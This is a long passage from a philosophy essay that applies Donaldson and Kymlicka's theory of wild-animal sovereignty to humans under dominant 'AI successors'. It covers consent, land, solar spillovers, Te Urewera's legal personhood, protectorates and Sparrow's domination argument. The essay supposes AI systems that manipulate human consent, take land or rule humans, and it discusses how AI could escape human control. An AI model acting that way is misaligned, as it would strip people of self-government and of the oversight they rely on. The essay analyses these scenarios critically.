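Death is the hardest case for the rule, because it harms nearly everyone and no community has ever been free of it. Donaldson and Kymlicka say that people try to prevent early and wrongful deaths but accept death itself as a fixed part of human life. They mention speculation about greatly extending human lives, or even achieving immortality by downloading minds to computers, but give two reasons for not making this a goal of justice. First, most people would think it wrong to spend endless resources on defeating death while so many preventable injustices remain. Second, a theory of justice has to start from human nature "as it is (or might plausibly become)". If people one day became post-human, they would need a new theory.

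An AI successor that could stop ageing would weaken both reasons. If it did the work with its own resources, humans would not have to neglect anything else. And once somebody could stop ageing, humans "might plausibly become" people who did not age.

The remark about post-human beings covers two very different changes. A woman who lives to 300 still has a body, neighbours and a home that an invader could take. The case for self-government does not depend on how long she lives. Someone who exists as software might be able to copy herself and might not need any particular place. A right that protects ways of life on a territory would fit her poorly, so Donaldson and Kymlicka may well be right that her case would need a new theory.

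Even then, the present theory would apply to the change, because the people deciding whether to become post-human would still be mortals with a right to govern themselves. An AI successor could not make everyone ageless without asking and then claim that the old theory no longer applied. Kymlicka's point that living animals would have to accept the exchange supports this. Mortality can therefore remain a limit on what AI successors may impose on humans and on what they may count as a human failure. But it is a poor reason to refuse people who ask for help, and an AI that could easily save a dying man could not justify refusing on the ground that theories of justice assume people die.

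Ending death could also start the kind of chain of interventions that Kymlicka fears. At 16 births a year per 1,000 people, close to the present world rate, a population in which nobody died would double in about 44 years. People would need more land or fewer children. Judges, landowners and party leaders might keep their positions for centuries unless new laws removed them. Humans could make these changes themselves, but if they could not agree, AI successors might feel obliged to ration births. They would then be managing humans much as people would manage a herd with food and contraceptives.

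### Consent and disagreement

The main difference between humans and wild animals here is that humans can ask for help, refuse it, understand its terms and disagree about it among themselves. Animals can also respond to proposals, which narrows the difference. In a 2026 podcast interview, Kymlicka describes politics with animals as an exchange of proposals in which people have to work out whether the animals are saying yes or no. Donaldson gives the example of squirrels in Kingston, which cross the streets on overhead wires and sometimes fall or get electrocuted. People could watch where the squirrels want to go and try out safer routes. But a squirrel can respond only to a route in front of it, whereas humans can reject a treaty because of a clause that will not matter for fifty years.

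Consent removes much of what is wrong with ambitious help. Paternalism means overriding someone's choice, so treating a patient who asks for it is not paternalistic. Humans could therefore accept help that would be wrong to give gazelles, including lifelong treatment or a permanent change in their way of life. They could also set conditions, such as an end date.

Consent counts for less if people cannot judge what they are agreeing to. Mannino thinks wild animals are in this position and that humans may have to act for them. AI successors could say the same about humans, and could use Horta's argument about the stray dog to claim that people who refused would have agreed if they had understood. They could then treat every refusal as consent. A persuasive enough AI successor might also get people to ask for almost anything, so a request alone would not prove much.

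Letting people try the help first would be better. Donaldson tells Meijer that humans, much like the olive baboons of Forest Troop, find it hard to imagine a different world and understand it much better once they have experienced it. She is talking about life with other animals, but the point also applies to offers from AI. A town could try AI-run courts for five years, provided it kept enough trained judges to return to human courts. People could try a drug against ageing if they could safely stop taking it. Turning oneself into software might be impossible to undo, so consent to it would need far more caution.

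The condition that a community must not reject help assumes that the community has a single answer, but humans would often be divided. This matters little for a cancer drug, because each patient can take it or leave it. But watching only volunteers would not prevent wars, so somebody would have to decide on surveillance for the whole group. In the podcast interview, Kymlicka says that only a society's members have the right to steer it, as long as they respect the rights of outsiders. On this view, AI successors could object if a human war harmed them, but they could not cast the deciding vote on how humans should keep the peace among themselves.

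Help that each person is free to refuse can still change life for those who refuse it. If people lured half of a group of flying squirrels away with heated boxes, the rest might be too few to keep one another warm. Human institutions also need enough members. Suppose a village school has 100 pupils and needs 60 to stay open, and AI successors offer every child a private tutor who teaches better than the school. Once 41 children have left, the school closes, and the other 59 lose it even though their parents turned the tutor down. The same could happen to the clinic and the local council. The village would then have lost the way of life that self-government was meant to protect, although nobody had conquered it or overridden anyone's choice.

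People already leave villages for cities, and few would say that those who stay may forbid it. Donaldson and Kymlicka value a people's freedom to find its own path, which must include the freedom to give up old customs. But no one plans which villages will empty as people move to cities, whereas AI successors might foresee the effects of each gift and choose what to offer, to whom and in what order. They could therefore be steering the village even if every family agreed to the gifts. They would steer it less if they made their offers through its own institutions, for example by training the school's teachers and letting the council decide whether to accept the tutors.

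Going through the community does not solve the problem when a life is at stake. Suppose a community votes to refuse the drug against ageing because it wants each generation to make way for the next, and then a dying woman asks AI successors for the drug. If they give it to her, they override the vote. If they don't, she dies for a way of life she no longer wants. Her basic rights forbid anyone to kill her but do not clearly entitle her to medicine from another society. Perhaps she should be free to leave, as Donaldson and Kymlicka think domesticated animals should be. She could then get the drug elsewhere, and the community could keep its law. But she would have to be well enough to travel, and if everyone left when they grew old, the community would lose its elders.

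## Territory, spillovers and how much humans could claim

AI successors could destroy humans' way of life by what they built nearby, even if they offered humans no help. A road, a poisoned river or a change in the climate can do this as surely as an invasion. Donaldson and Kymlicka's theory therefore covers both land and harm that crosses from one community's land into another's. These parts bear most directly on how much of the world AI successors would have to leave to humans.

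### What humans owe across the border

Donaldson and Kymlicka think humans owe wild animals more than respect for their borders. Humans must also share risks fairly with them, avoid spillover (harm that one community's activity causes inside another's territory), compensate them for the harm humans do, and put right historical injustices. Donaldson and Kymlicka call these duties of justice, so the law should enforce them, and somebody should represent wild animals whenever human decisions affect them.

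Humans would immediately stop extending buildings, roads and mines into wild land, polluting it and changing its climate. The human population could grow only if the area people have already developed could sustainably support the extra numbers. Kymlicka complained to GBS Schweiz that people treat wild land as *terra nullius*, land belonging to nobody, which is how colonial governments described inhabited land they wanted.

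The ban on expansion is the easiest duty to state and check. Duties about spillovers are harder. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so a forest's climate would remain altered long after people stopped burning fuel. People would have to compensate the animals for that, and since animals have no use for money, room to move may be the most useful compensation. Donaldson and Kymlicka report that climate ecologists see the corridor between Algonquin Park and the Adirondacks as one of the best hopes in eastern North America for animals that must shift their ranges north. A right to one fixed patch of land would do little for these animals, because warming can make the patch uninhabitable.

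People also cannot remove every risk to wild animals. Ships sometimes hit whales, and only ending shipping would prevent this entirely. Sharing the risk fairly would presumably mean that shipping companies slow their ships or take longer routes, so that whales do not bear all the danger of shipping that benefits only people.

### Free movement and the right to place

The philosopher Avery Kolers, on whom Donaldson and Kymlicka draw, distinguishes two views of land. Terrestrial cosmopolitans believe that everyone has an equal right to the whole world, so no group has a special claim to any part of it. Others believe in a right to place, meaning that each individual or group has an equal right to possess somewhere in particular. Donaldson and Kymlicka hold the second view and attribute the first to Cochrane.

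Donaldson and Kymlicka accept that individuals have an interest in moving freely. But communities also have an interest in governing themselves, and Donaldson and Kymlicka think self-government requires control over who enters. Their main evidence is the colonization of the Americas, which Europeans often justified by appealing to everyone's right to the earth. That doctrine gave some weight to the interests of the people already living there, but the interests of the larger and stronger party easily outweighed them, and prejudice about Indigenous ways of life added to the imbalance. Donaldson and Kymlicka conclude that weaker peoples need a claim to their land that comes before any weighing of interests.

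Donaldson and Kymlicka think free movement would be even worse for animals. Wild animals would gain the right to enter human settlements, which most of them avoid, and lose the right to keep humans out. A swift fox adapted to the short-grass prairie of Saskatchewan has no use for access to the rest of the world, and neither does a hogfish on the Belize reef. Donaldson and Kymlicka call the doctrine "suspiciously convenient" for humans, as it once was for seafaring Europeans.

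This is a good argument against free movement, but Cochrane did not defend free movement in the article that Donaldson and Kymlicka were answering. He argued that every sentient animal has a right to a safe and secure home, whether that is a house, a protected forest or a wilderness. Donaldson and Kymlicka also quote him as if he would protect habitats only where this was not "particularly onerous" for humans, but he used those words about medical care for wild animals, not about land.

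Cochrane later endorsed free movement, along with local territory rights for animals, in his 2018 book *Sentientist Politics*, as Milburn (2020) reports in *Sentientist politics gone wild*. In a summary of the book printed with Milburn's comments, Cochrane says that strong habitat rights could restrict human expansion without giving animals sovereignty. *Zoopolis* and Cochrane therefore both want to protect habitat from human expansion. They disagree about whether wild animals should be foreigners with their own land or members of a political community shared with humans, with institutions that would weigh everyone's interests and include representatives for animals.

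Cochrane's other objection in 2013 was that wild animals neither know nor respect borders. Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that animals move in predictable ways. Large predators keep territories big enough to feed them, and wildebeest follow the same routes from wet season to dry season. Governments already plan conservation around such patterns. This answers the objection for wildebeest, but less well for the species Cochrane mentions that move into new territory because of crowding.

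In the reversed case, free movement would favor AI successors over humans. AI successors could settle on human farmland, while humans could move to places built for machines, where they might not be able to breathe. Shared institutions would not necessarily help. If they weighed everyone's interests and there were a thousand AI successors for every human, the humans living in a river valley could lose it even after a fair hearing. Cochrane's habitat rights would prevent this only if they set a fixed limit instead of being one more interest to weigh. The argument from the Americas is strongest here.

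If nobody could cross borders, however, humans would lose more than a swift fox would. People migrate, marry abroad and flee bad governments, and a dying woman whose community has banned a drug may need to go elsewhere. Humans would therefore want to keep AI successors out while remaining free to leave. In remarks to GBS Schweiz, Kymlicka describes sovereignty as a secure position from which a people can negotiate over trade and travel. This suggests humans could have both, with people and goods crossing borders on terms both sides accepted.

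### Where humans already live

The right to place would protect most of what humans now use. AI successors could not clear a town to build a data centre, however valuable it was. The right should also cover fishing grounds and summer pastures, since wildebeest have a claim to land they use for only part of the year. AI successors could not use their own growing numbers to justify taking more land, because Donaldson and Kymlicka do not let human population growth justify taking more wild land. This limit matters a great deal because AI successors could copy themselves in minutes.

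Donaldson and Kymlicka's ban on expansion takes the present extent of human development as its baseline, so the amount of land it protects depends on when that baseline is set. If AI successors bought half the world's farmland and adopted the theory a year later, they could keep that land and promise to take no more. Humans would have to appeal to the duty to put right past injustices, and they would struggle to show an injustice if the owners had sold willingly. Much of the land could change hands this way in the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Humans therefore have a reason to want the baseline set early, while they still hold most of the land.

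Kolers's definition also leaves a gap, because it says the place a group has a right to is "possibly, but not necessarily" where the group already is. An AI successor could take this as permission to move everyone to one comfortable continent. Donaldson and Kymlicka would object that this is displacement, though humans, unlike the fox, could seldom say that they were unable to live anywhere else.

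AI successors might also have a claim to places on Earth. Their data centres would have stood near human towns for decades, and Donaldson and Kymlicka argue that liminal animals may stay where they have settled. If AI successors can hold rights at all, humans probably could not use the theory to justify making them leave Earth.

### A claim to space

Most wild animals need a particular kind of place and make no plans to live elsewhere or spread their species. People, however, establish colonies, and some hope that their grandchildren will live on Mars. AI successors could therefore leave all inhabited land alone and still block plans that matter to many people.

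The theory gives human plans to settle Mars little protection. Sovereignty protects ways of life tied to a particular territory, and nobody yet has a way of life on Mars. Donaldson and Kymlicka deny that humans have a right to expand over the whole Earth because others already live on the wild land. As far as anyone knows, nobody lives on Mars, so unlike wild land on Earth, it could accurately be called *terra nullius*. The theory would therefore allow humans to settle there, but it would equally allow AI successors to get there first and take all of it.

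Existing law would help humans only a little. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim any part of space as national territory but leaves all of them free to explore and use it. If AI successors followed the same principle, they could not claim Mars as territory. They could still use it, though, and whoever had the most ships would benefit most from that freedom.

Humans could instead argue that space is a commons, a resource that several communities use on agreed terms. Donaldson and Kymlicka apply this model to shared places on Earth, but only to particular local commons with particular users. They reject theories of a "global commons" because they fear colonizers could use them to deny that any people has a claim to its own place. A human claim to a share of the solar system would therefore need a different basis.

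John Locke's theory of property is a more promising basis for a human claim. Locke held that people may take unowned land if they leave enough, and as good, for others. AI successors that took every planet but one would hardly meet that condition. But the theory supports a claim to a fair share of things nobody owns, which humans could make even if they had no right to govern themselves. The size of that share would also depend on how AI successors were counted. If there were ten trillion of them and ten billion humans, equal shares for each individual would give humans about a thousandth of the total.

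Humans could make two smaller claims from within Donaldson and Kymlicka's theory. Kymlicka suggests corridors for animals that migrate across other communities' land, and humans might claim a similar right of passage through space. If AI successors turned back every human ship, they would be confining humans and not merely declining to share. Humans could also claim room for the telescopes and spacecraft they needed to defend themselves against asteroids without depending on AI successors.

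Large human settlements in space would raise a further problem if the settlers took animals with them. Wild Animal Initiative, which promotes research on the welfare of wild animals, counts the spread of animal suffering beyond Earth among the risks of space exploration in a world transformed by AI. An AI successor that shared this concern might let people settle Mars but not stock lakes there with fish.

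### One part in two billion

A thousandth of the solar system sounds small, but it is vastly more than humans have now. Sunlight is the simplest measure. Earth, seen from the Sun, is a disc with a radius of 6,371 kilometres at a distance of about 150 million kilometres. The Sun shines in all directions, so Earth's share is the area of that disc divided by the area of a sphere with a radius equal to the distance:

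πR² ÷ 4πd² = R² ÷ 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, so a thousandth of that output would be more than two million times Earth's share. Earth's share is still ample for human purposes. It is about 174,000 terawatts, nearly 9,000 times the roughly 20 terawatts that people use from all their fuels and power stations.

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's energy, so AI successors that wanted that energy could leave Earth its full share and lose almost none of it. But humans would be safe only if the successors also controlled how their structures affected Earth.

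If those structures blocked 1% of the sunlight on its way to Earth, the planet would absorb about 2.4 watts less per square metre, out of an average of about 240. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.9 watts per square metre, and climate scientists' best estimate is that this would warm the planet by about 3°C. At the same rate, losing 1% of sunlight would cool it by nearly 2°C. Losing a little over 3% would cool it by about 6°C, roughly the difference between the last ice age and the centuries before industry.

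AI successors could avoid shading Earth and still do damage, because collectors that use sunlight must eventually shed the energy as heat. Suppose they took 1% of the Sun's output and shed their heat evenly in all directions. Earth would receive its normal sunlight plus about 3.4 watts per square metre of extra heat, and would absorb nearly all of that heat.

| Cause | Change in Earth's energy balance, before temperatures respond (watts per square metre) |
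|---|---|
| Structures block 1% of Earth's sunlight and send their heat elsewhere | about −2.4 |
| Collectors take 1% of the Sun's output, never shade Earth and shed heat evenly | up to about +3.4 |
| Human influence on the climate since 1750 | about +3 |
| Doubled carbon dioxide | about +3.9 |

AI successors could leave humans all of their sunlight and still make Earth far too hot for anyone to survive. If collectors took nearly all of the Sun's output and left a gap only for Earth, their waste heat would bring Earth about as much energy as sunlight does. Earth would then absorb more than twice as much energy as it does now.

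Solar collectors could easily avoid shading Earth. Halfway to the Sun, the beam of light that reaches Earth is about 700,000 kilometres wide. If collectors at that distance had evenly spread orbits, each would be inside the beam for only five or six millionths of the time. It could turn edge-on for those moments and lose almost no energy. Directing the collectors' heat away from Earth would probably be a greater burden, because they would have fewer directions in which to shed it.

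Small spillovers would also add up. A structure that dimmed sunlight by 0.01% would be hard to notice, since the Sun's output varies by about 0.1% over its eleven-year cycle, but a hundred such structures would cool the planet by nearly 2°C. Each builder could truthfully say that its contribution was negligible, as each driver can now. A duty to avoid spillovers would therefore have to cap the total, and humans would need a hearing before AI successors built anything that used up part of it, though this leaves open how humans could hold AI successors to the cap.

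For these reasons, humans would do better to claim stable conditions on Earth than a share of the Sun. The Dish with One Spoon, a treaty under which two peoples share land without dividing it, suggests the right form for this claim. Nobody would own the Sun, and nobody could use it in a way that stopped others from living as they do.

A 1% cut in sunlight would offset most of the heating humans have caused so far, which roughly supports an argument AI successors might make, that a little shade would do humans good. But shade would not remove the carbon dioxide that is making the oceans more acidic, it would change rainfall, and the planet would warm quickly if the shade were ever withdrawn. Humans could reasonably agree to shade on terms they had negotiated. If AI successors imposed it, they would be setting the temperature of every human country, which is close to alien rule.

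### What wild animals could claim against humans

AI successors that accepted Donaldson and Kymlicka's theory would owe wild animals the same respect for their territory that they owed humans. Humans do not show animals that respect. They still clear roughly 10 million hectares of forest a year, mostly for farming. If AI successors protected human territory while humans went on taking animals' territory, they would be applying the theory to only one of the two weaker parties.

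People farm about 4.8 billion hectares, more than a third of the world's 13 billion hectares of land outside Antarctica. Roughly two thirds of the farmland is pasture and the rest is cropland. Towns and roads take up about 1% of all land.

The ban on expansion would let humans keep all the land they already occupy. Donaldson and Kymlicka want people to live "smarter and better" on these sites and do not ask them to leave. But much of the farmland was once wild animals' territory, so AI successors that took seriously the duty to put right historical injustices might conclude that humans should give some of it back.

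Humans could give back a great deal of land without going hungry. Pasture and animal feed take up roughly three quarters of farmland, and the theory already forbids killing animals for food. If people lived on plants, they could feed themselves from something like 1.2 billion hectares. With towns and roads added, they would need about a tenth of the land, compared with nearly two fifths today. The real figure would be higher, since retired cattle would need somewhere to graze. Some herding peoples live on grassland too dry for crops, and they would lose their way of life if they had to give up that land.

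Such a transfer would also be unfair if the burden fell only on the people who happened to live there, since a ranching family did not clear the world's forests. Kymlicka objects to sacrificing living animals for their descendants, and by the same reasoning AI successors should not ruin living ranchers to make up for wrongs done centuries ago. The successors could instead move the boundary slowly, pay the people affected and ask for the largest contribution from the societies that had gained most.

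Humans would also have good reason to watch what happened to the land afterwards. AI successors could fairly say they were applying the theory if wolves and bison moved in. But if they built data centres there, they would be doing what European settlers did in the Americas, and their concern for wolves would look as "suspiciously convenient" as the settlers' belief in free movement.

Donaldson and Kymlicka's more recent account of shared land points to a milder outcome. AI successors that followed it would have less reason to move humans off the land and more reason to regulate how they used it. Canada could build its railway across the Frontenac Arch if moose and wolves could still get past it. People could go on living almost anywhere. But animals live almost everywhere people do, so AI successors would have grounds to object to almost anything people built. Humans might end up with more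 land but less control over it.

AI successors with different views about animals would treat human land differently. Wild Animal Initiative points out that conservationists and animal rights advocates mostly want to leave nature alone, while those who focus on welfare want to reduce wild animals' suffering whatever its cause. Donaldson and Kymlicka note that some welfare advocates argue for reducing wild habitat rather than saving it. An AI successor that agreed with these advocates might prefer a cornfield to a marsh full of dying tadpoles and let humans keep all their farmland. Humans would be unwise to rely on its support, because it would value their land for the suffering it prevented and might judge human towns the same way.

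Humans and wild animals would often be on the same side against AI successors. A dimmer Sun would harm hogfish on a reef as well as farmers on shore. Donaldson and Kymlicka treat a whole habitat as one political unit because everyone in it loses if outsiders wreck it, and that reasoning would then apply to the whole Earth. Humans could ask for a stable climate on behalf of every creature that depends on one, which would be a stronger claim than one made for themselves alone. But human activity has already changed Earth's energy balance by more than a 1% dimming would, so AI successors could fairly ask humans to stop causing the harm that humans wanted them to avoid.

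## Self-government that rests on the stronger party's restraint

A cap on how much AI successors may dim the Sun gives humans little protection if nobody can enforce it. Wild animals have the same problem with humans. They cannot enforce their own rights, so Donaldson and Kymlicka's theory relies on humans to enforce those rights against one another. Under AI predominance, the only party strong enough to protect humans might also be the main threat to them.

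### Interspecies diplomacy

Donaldson and Kymlicka want humans to give up their territorial claims to many of the places where wild animals live, such as deserts, high mountains, boreal forests and parts of the ocean. They also want humans to enlarge and connect these places, partly as restitution for past injustice. Relations across the border would become a kind of international diplomacy, or treaty federalism, in which self-governing communities govern their relations by treaty.

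Wild animals cannot sign treaties, so humans would do nearly all the work of this interspecies diplomacy. A parliament would have to give up its claim to the land and forbid its citizens to hunt, log or mine there. Police and courts would have to enforce the ban, and someone would have to speak for the animals when a nearby town wanted a road. Donaldson and Kymlicka find partial models in autonomous regions within federations, dependencies and microstates, Indigenous-led conservation areas, and laws under which land owns itself. They think lawmakers could restructure many of these arrangements to support animal self-government.

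In the talk *Doing Politics with Wild Animals*, Kymlicka accepts that representing animals in human institutions and recognising their communities, though both important, are not politics that humans and animals do together. A hogfish may lose little without shared politics, since it mostly needs people to stay away. Humans under a dominant AI would lose more, because they would want a part in making any rules that bound them.

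### Who speaks for Te Urewera

Te Urewera is a forest in New Zealand and the homeland of Tūhoe, a Māori people. It became a national park in 1954 (Ruru 2014, *Tūhoe-Crown settlement*). The Crown owned the park, and Tūhoe had no formally recognised status in it. The *Te Urewera–Tūhoe Bill* (New Zealand Parliament 2013) proposed in its explanatory note that Te Urewera should "effectively own itself, in perpetuity".

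New Zealand's *Te Urewera Act 2014* ended Crown ownership of Te Urewera and made it a legal person that holds title to its own land. Like a company, it can own property and sue, but people have to act for it. A board does this, and the state keeps some control over most of what the board does.

| Matter | Who decides | What the state can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Seats on the board | A Tūhoe trust appoints six members and the Minister of Conservation three | Replace its own three members at any time |
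| Contested votes | 80% of those voting, including at least two of the Minister's members | Block a decision with two of its three members |
| Budget | The board, the trust's chief executive and the head of the conservation department agree it together | Withhold agreement |
| Bylaws | The board drafts them with the trust and the department | Refuse approval |
| Releasing organisms to control pests | The Minister, after consulting the board | Approve a release that the board opposes, if the management plan allows it |
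| Removing land | Parliament | Pass a new Act |

The board votes only if its chair, who always comes from the Tūhoe side, decides that consensus is not practicable. When all nine members vote, the 80% threshold requires eight votes, so any two members can block a decision, whichever side appointed them. Members must promise not to put their own interests ahead of Te Urewera's. The side that appointed a member can remove them for breaking this promise, but Te Urewera itself has no power to do so. Anyone may start legal proceedings under the Act, so enforcement does not depend entirely on the government.

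The forest's self-ownership protects some of its animals much more than others. A person who disturbs a native bird's nest without permission can face two years in prison or a fine of NZ$100,000. But the Act also directs everyone exercising powers under it to see that introduced animals are "exterminated" as far as possible. A possum whose ancestors have lived in the forest for a century gets no protection, although Donaldson and Kymlicka would give it an inviolable right to life. AI successors could likewise make the whole Earth a legal person, appoint a conscientious board and class humans outside Africa as an introduced species. Human communities would therefore need a right of their own in addition to the place's right.

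Sanders (2018) argues that a primary purpose of granting personhood was to regulate relations among humans by settling whether the Crown or Māori peoples may act for the land. Reynecke (2022) warns that legal personhood can entrench existing imbalances of power while appearing to give greater influence. The Minister's power over bylaws supports the warning. Still, Tūhoe gained real influence, going from no formal status in the park to appointing two thirds of its board. They won this by pressing claims and negotiating, which the forest could not do. Humans under AI successors would be more like Tūhoe in this respect.

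New Zealand's courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament because the country has no supreme constitution. Te Urewera will therefore own itself "in perpetuity" only as long as each new parliament leaves the law alone.

### Protectorates and unequal neighbours

In *Wild Animal Protectorates*, the philosopher Dan Hooley (2022) argues that "sovereignty" is the wrong word for an arrangement like this. He thinks that the concept fits wild animals' interests poorly, that using it here stretches it beyond recognition and, above all, that it obscures the work human states must do to stop their own citizens from harming wild animals. Hooley would instead recognise wild animal protectorates, modelled on protected states, which he thinks would deal better with borders, political representation and international protection.

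Historical protectorates varied greatly in how much they governed themselves. Tonga, a British protected state from 1900 to 1970, kept its monarch and much of its internal government while Britain handled its foreign affairs. In Morocco, a French protectorate from 1912 to 1956, the sultan stayed on his throne but French officials largely ran the country.

Hooley's word, "protectorate," fits wild animals' situation better than "sovereignty" does, because somebody has to guard the border and "protectorate" implies that this duty falls on the party with the power to do it. Donaldson and Kymlicka might not object much, since they already count dependencies among their models. But Kymlicka told GBS Schweiz that sovereignty should protect peoples from outsiders who would turn them into client states, and a protectorate can easily become a client state.

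Calling the arrangement a protectorate would matter more for humans than for wild animals. Humans who accepted that status might also accept that AI successors should speak for them in dealings with outsiders, as Britain did for Tonga. Hogfish lose nothing by having a spokesperson, but humans would, because they can speak for themselves. Humans could ask AI successors to restrain other AI systems without giving the successors any further authority.

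According to Bauböck, states have an equal right to be left alone and an equal role in making international law through agreements and practice. Tuvalu, for example, has as many votes in the United Nations General Assembly as India. Bauböck accepts that something like the right to be left alone can apply to wild animals, but he doubts that they can make law. Human states would write any treaty about a wild territory, and international bodies would monitor it, so the relation would remain unequal. He wants people to admit this because states will work together on climate change or the risks of AI only if they treat one another as equal lawmakers. Extending this idea of equality to communities that cannot make law might weaken it for those that can.

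Donaldson and Kymlicka point out that Indigenous peoples of the Great Lakes region regard animals as nations and as parties to their treaties. This is an alternative to Bauböck's account because a party can have claims under a treaty it did not help draft, though humans still do the drafting.

Humans could draft treaties with AI successors, so Bauböck's reason for denying animals equality would not apply to them at first, though it might later. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI systems to make and enforce law as well as be subject to it. He warns that AI might change rules too quickly for people to know what they are, reason in ways that people cannot follow, or demand precautions that no human could take. Humans in such a system might keep their right to be left alone but lose any real part in deciding what that right means.

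### Domination by a kind AI

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if humans were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. The philosopher Robert Sparrow uses the remark against people who hope to make superintelligent AI safe by making it friendly. He argues that a friendly AI could still leave humans unfree.

Sparrow relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination. One party dominates another if it has the power to interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning that nothing forces it to respect the other's interests and opinions. A master who never gives his slave an order still dominates him, because he could do so at any time. A government need not dominate its citizens, because they can challenge its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it.

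Sparrow's argument runs as follows:

1. People are unfree if another party could interfere with them at will, even if it never does.
2. A superintelligent AI could defeat human attempts to limit its power, so it could interfere with humans at will.
3. Humans would therefore be unfree under such an AI, however kind it was.

Sparrow argues that even if an AI consulted humans and did only what they decided, they would still depend on its willingness to go on consulting them, since they could not remove it from power. He also doubts that engineers could make a superintelligence that could never want to harm humans, or that an AI with that limit would really be an agent. Making its motives permanent would also be dangerous if the engineers had made a mistake.

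Pettit suggests testing for domination by asking whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow thinks humans under a superintelligent AI would fail this test, because they would always have a reason to please the AI, much as dogs have a reason to please their owners. He concludes that anyone who expects superintelligence has a strong reason to stop the research that could produce it.

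Life in a self-governing reserve would be very different from life as a pet. An owner decides when a dog eats, where it walks and whether it has puppies, while humans in a reserve would decide such things for themselves, perhaps for centuries. But if AI successors could abolish the reserve whenever they liked, they would still dominate the people in it. Sparrow's argument therefore refutes the claim that a reserve would make humans fully free.

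Even if this argument is right, a reserve can still be better than pethood, because domination comes in degrees and can cover more or fewer choices. Suppose a journalist publishes an article that AI successors dislike. If they supply her food and electricity, they can punish her quietly by cutting her off. If she lives in a reserve with its own farms and power stations, they have to break a treaty and cross a border to punish her. She has less reason to flatter them, even though they could still crush the whole reserve.

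### Whether the argument proves too much

Humans could wipe out almost any wolf pack. They would still have that power if every country made the proposals in *Zoopolis* law, and a later government could repeal those laws. On Sparrow's reasoning, humans would seem to dominate wild animals whatever they did, short of giving up modern technology. A theory that counts both the most respectful society and the most brutal one as dominating wild animals needs some explanation.

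A defender of Pettit could reply that a power counts as domination only if some agent can use it at will. Humanity as a whole is not such an agent, since it has no government and rarely agrees. An individual hunter is an agent, but good laws can stop him. Iceland's position is similar. It has no army, and Britain occupied it in 1940, but Icelanders are not dominated, because an invader today would have to take account of its own voters, its treaties and other states.

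This reply helps only in part, because states are agents, and those that license wolf culls plausibly dominate wolves. Laws, courts and neighbouring states can make a cull harder to order, but while humans are so much stronger, no law can rule it out for good. Defenders of Pettit can accept this result without absurdity if they treat domination as something to reduce. They should still grant that restraint matters, since a pack in a protected forest is far better off than one under a licensed cull.

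The reply would be weaker still against AI successors. Billions of copies of one system that had the same goals and could coordinate instantly might be much closer to a single agent than humanity has ever been. How far AI successors dominated humans would therefore depend on whether they acted as one agent or as many.

### What could hold AI successors to their word

If AI successors were many and independent, they might live under laws they enforced against one another. If one of them seized a human town, others could stop it, much as the police can stop a citizen who seizes a neighbour's house, so the humans in the town would not have to be strong themselves.

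Kolt's account of AI and law suggests several weaknesses in this plan. Authorities could disable a lawbreaking AI or confiscate its assets, but its motives may be so unlike human ones that the threat would not deter it. AI systems that help write the law could write it in their own favour. Some scholars want to give AI systems legal rights, such as the right to make contracts, partly so that the systems gain from peaceful dealings with people. Kolt thinks this could backfire, because corporations have used their legal status to shape the law to their advantage.

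He also points out that many AI agents may run on a few underlying models and so share flaws. Suppose a court has nine AI judges, each with a one-in-ten chance of wrongly approving the seizure of human land. If they err independently, a majority will approve it in about one case in 1,100, but if they are copies that think alike, all nine will approve it in one case in ten. Many AI judges would protect humans only if the judges differed, and even then not if most of them wanted human land for themselves.

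Humans still control AI systems, so they could in principle also make treaties early, before they lose the power to set terms. The history of such treaties is discouraging. The Haudenosaunee and the Dutch made the Two Row Wampum in 1613, when there were few settlers. As the number of settlers grew, the states they founded violated the treaty by taking land and trying to assimilate the Haudenosaunee.

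The treaty still has some value, because it gives the Haudenosaunee a standard for judging what settlers did. Te Urewera's status came out of a settlement under the Treaty of Waitangi, which the Crown signed with many Māori chiefs in 1840. An early promise can therefore become the basis for redress generations later. But this redress took 174 years, and it came only because New Zealand's government had accepted that the Crown had done wrong.

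It is also unclear who would sign for the AI side. The Dutch could bind a continuing colony and state. Today's AI systems have no legal standing, and later systems might see no reason to honour earlier agreements. For now, the nearest equivalent to a treaty would be laws that bind AI companies, together with arrangements that would outlast human leverage, such as keeping farms, power stations and factories that AI does not run. Another possibility, based on Lo and Zhao's model, is that AI would have more reason to look after humans as long as it needed them for repairs.

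The wording of an early agreement would matter too. Parliament granted Te Urewera its rights. In Canada, by contrast, the provinces have powers that the central government did not delegate to them, and Indigenous nations never ceded their inherent right to govern themselves. Human self-government is older than any AI, so humans could insist that a treaty recognise it as something they already had. AI successors could still crush it, but they could not argue that they were only taking back what AIs had granted.

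Someone could also reply to Sparrow that non-interference is valuable even without a guarantee. Many people think of freedom as not being interfered with. On this view, insecurity is bad mainly because it makes interference more likely, so the level of risk matters. If there is a 1% chance each year that AI successors will abolish a reserve, it has about a 37% chance of lasting a century. If the annual risk is 0.1%, it has about a 90% chance. People would have good reason to prefer the safer reserve, though AI successors could abolish either at will.

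This reply is right that the odds matter a great deal, but it misses some of what insecurity does to people. Tenants whose landlord could evict them at any moment may never plant an orchard or complain about the roof, even if he leaves them alone for forty years. Wild animals escape this part of the harm because they don't worry that a parliament will repeal their protection. Restraint without a guarantee could therefore give a hogfish nearly everything it needs, but it would give humans less, because they would know they depended on it.

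### What language adds

Human language would remove some of the guesswork from diplomacy. The board of Te Urewera has to work out what is good for a forest, but humans could tell AI successors what they wanted and object before any damage was done. They could refuse particular kinds of help, point out when a new power line would breach an agreement, and dismiss their own negotiators. AI successors would undo much of this advantage if they chose which humans to listen to.

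The advantage also depends on the size of the gap in understanding. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer uses seven invented memoirs by humans who serve ants to explore what would happen if ants could get humans to do what ants wanted, as defined by the ants' own concepts. He leaves aside whether a superintelligent AI would want to follow human instructions and asks whether those instructions could make sense when the AI has options that no human could imagine.

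In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters with spears. They focus so narrowly on these jobs that they never study disease, and they don't know what to do when a plague kills the colonies. In another, humans find killing anteaters so satisfying that they farm them, release them beside ant colonies and spear them, though not always in time. The ants could not have forbidden anteater farms because they could not conceive of them.

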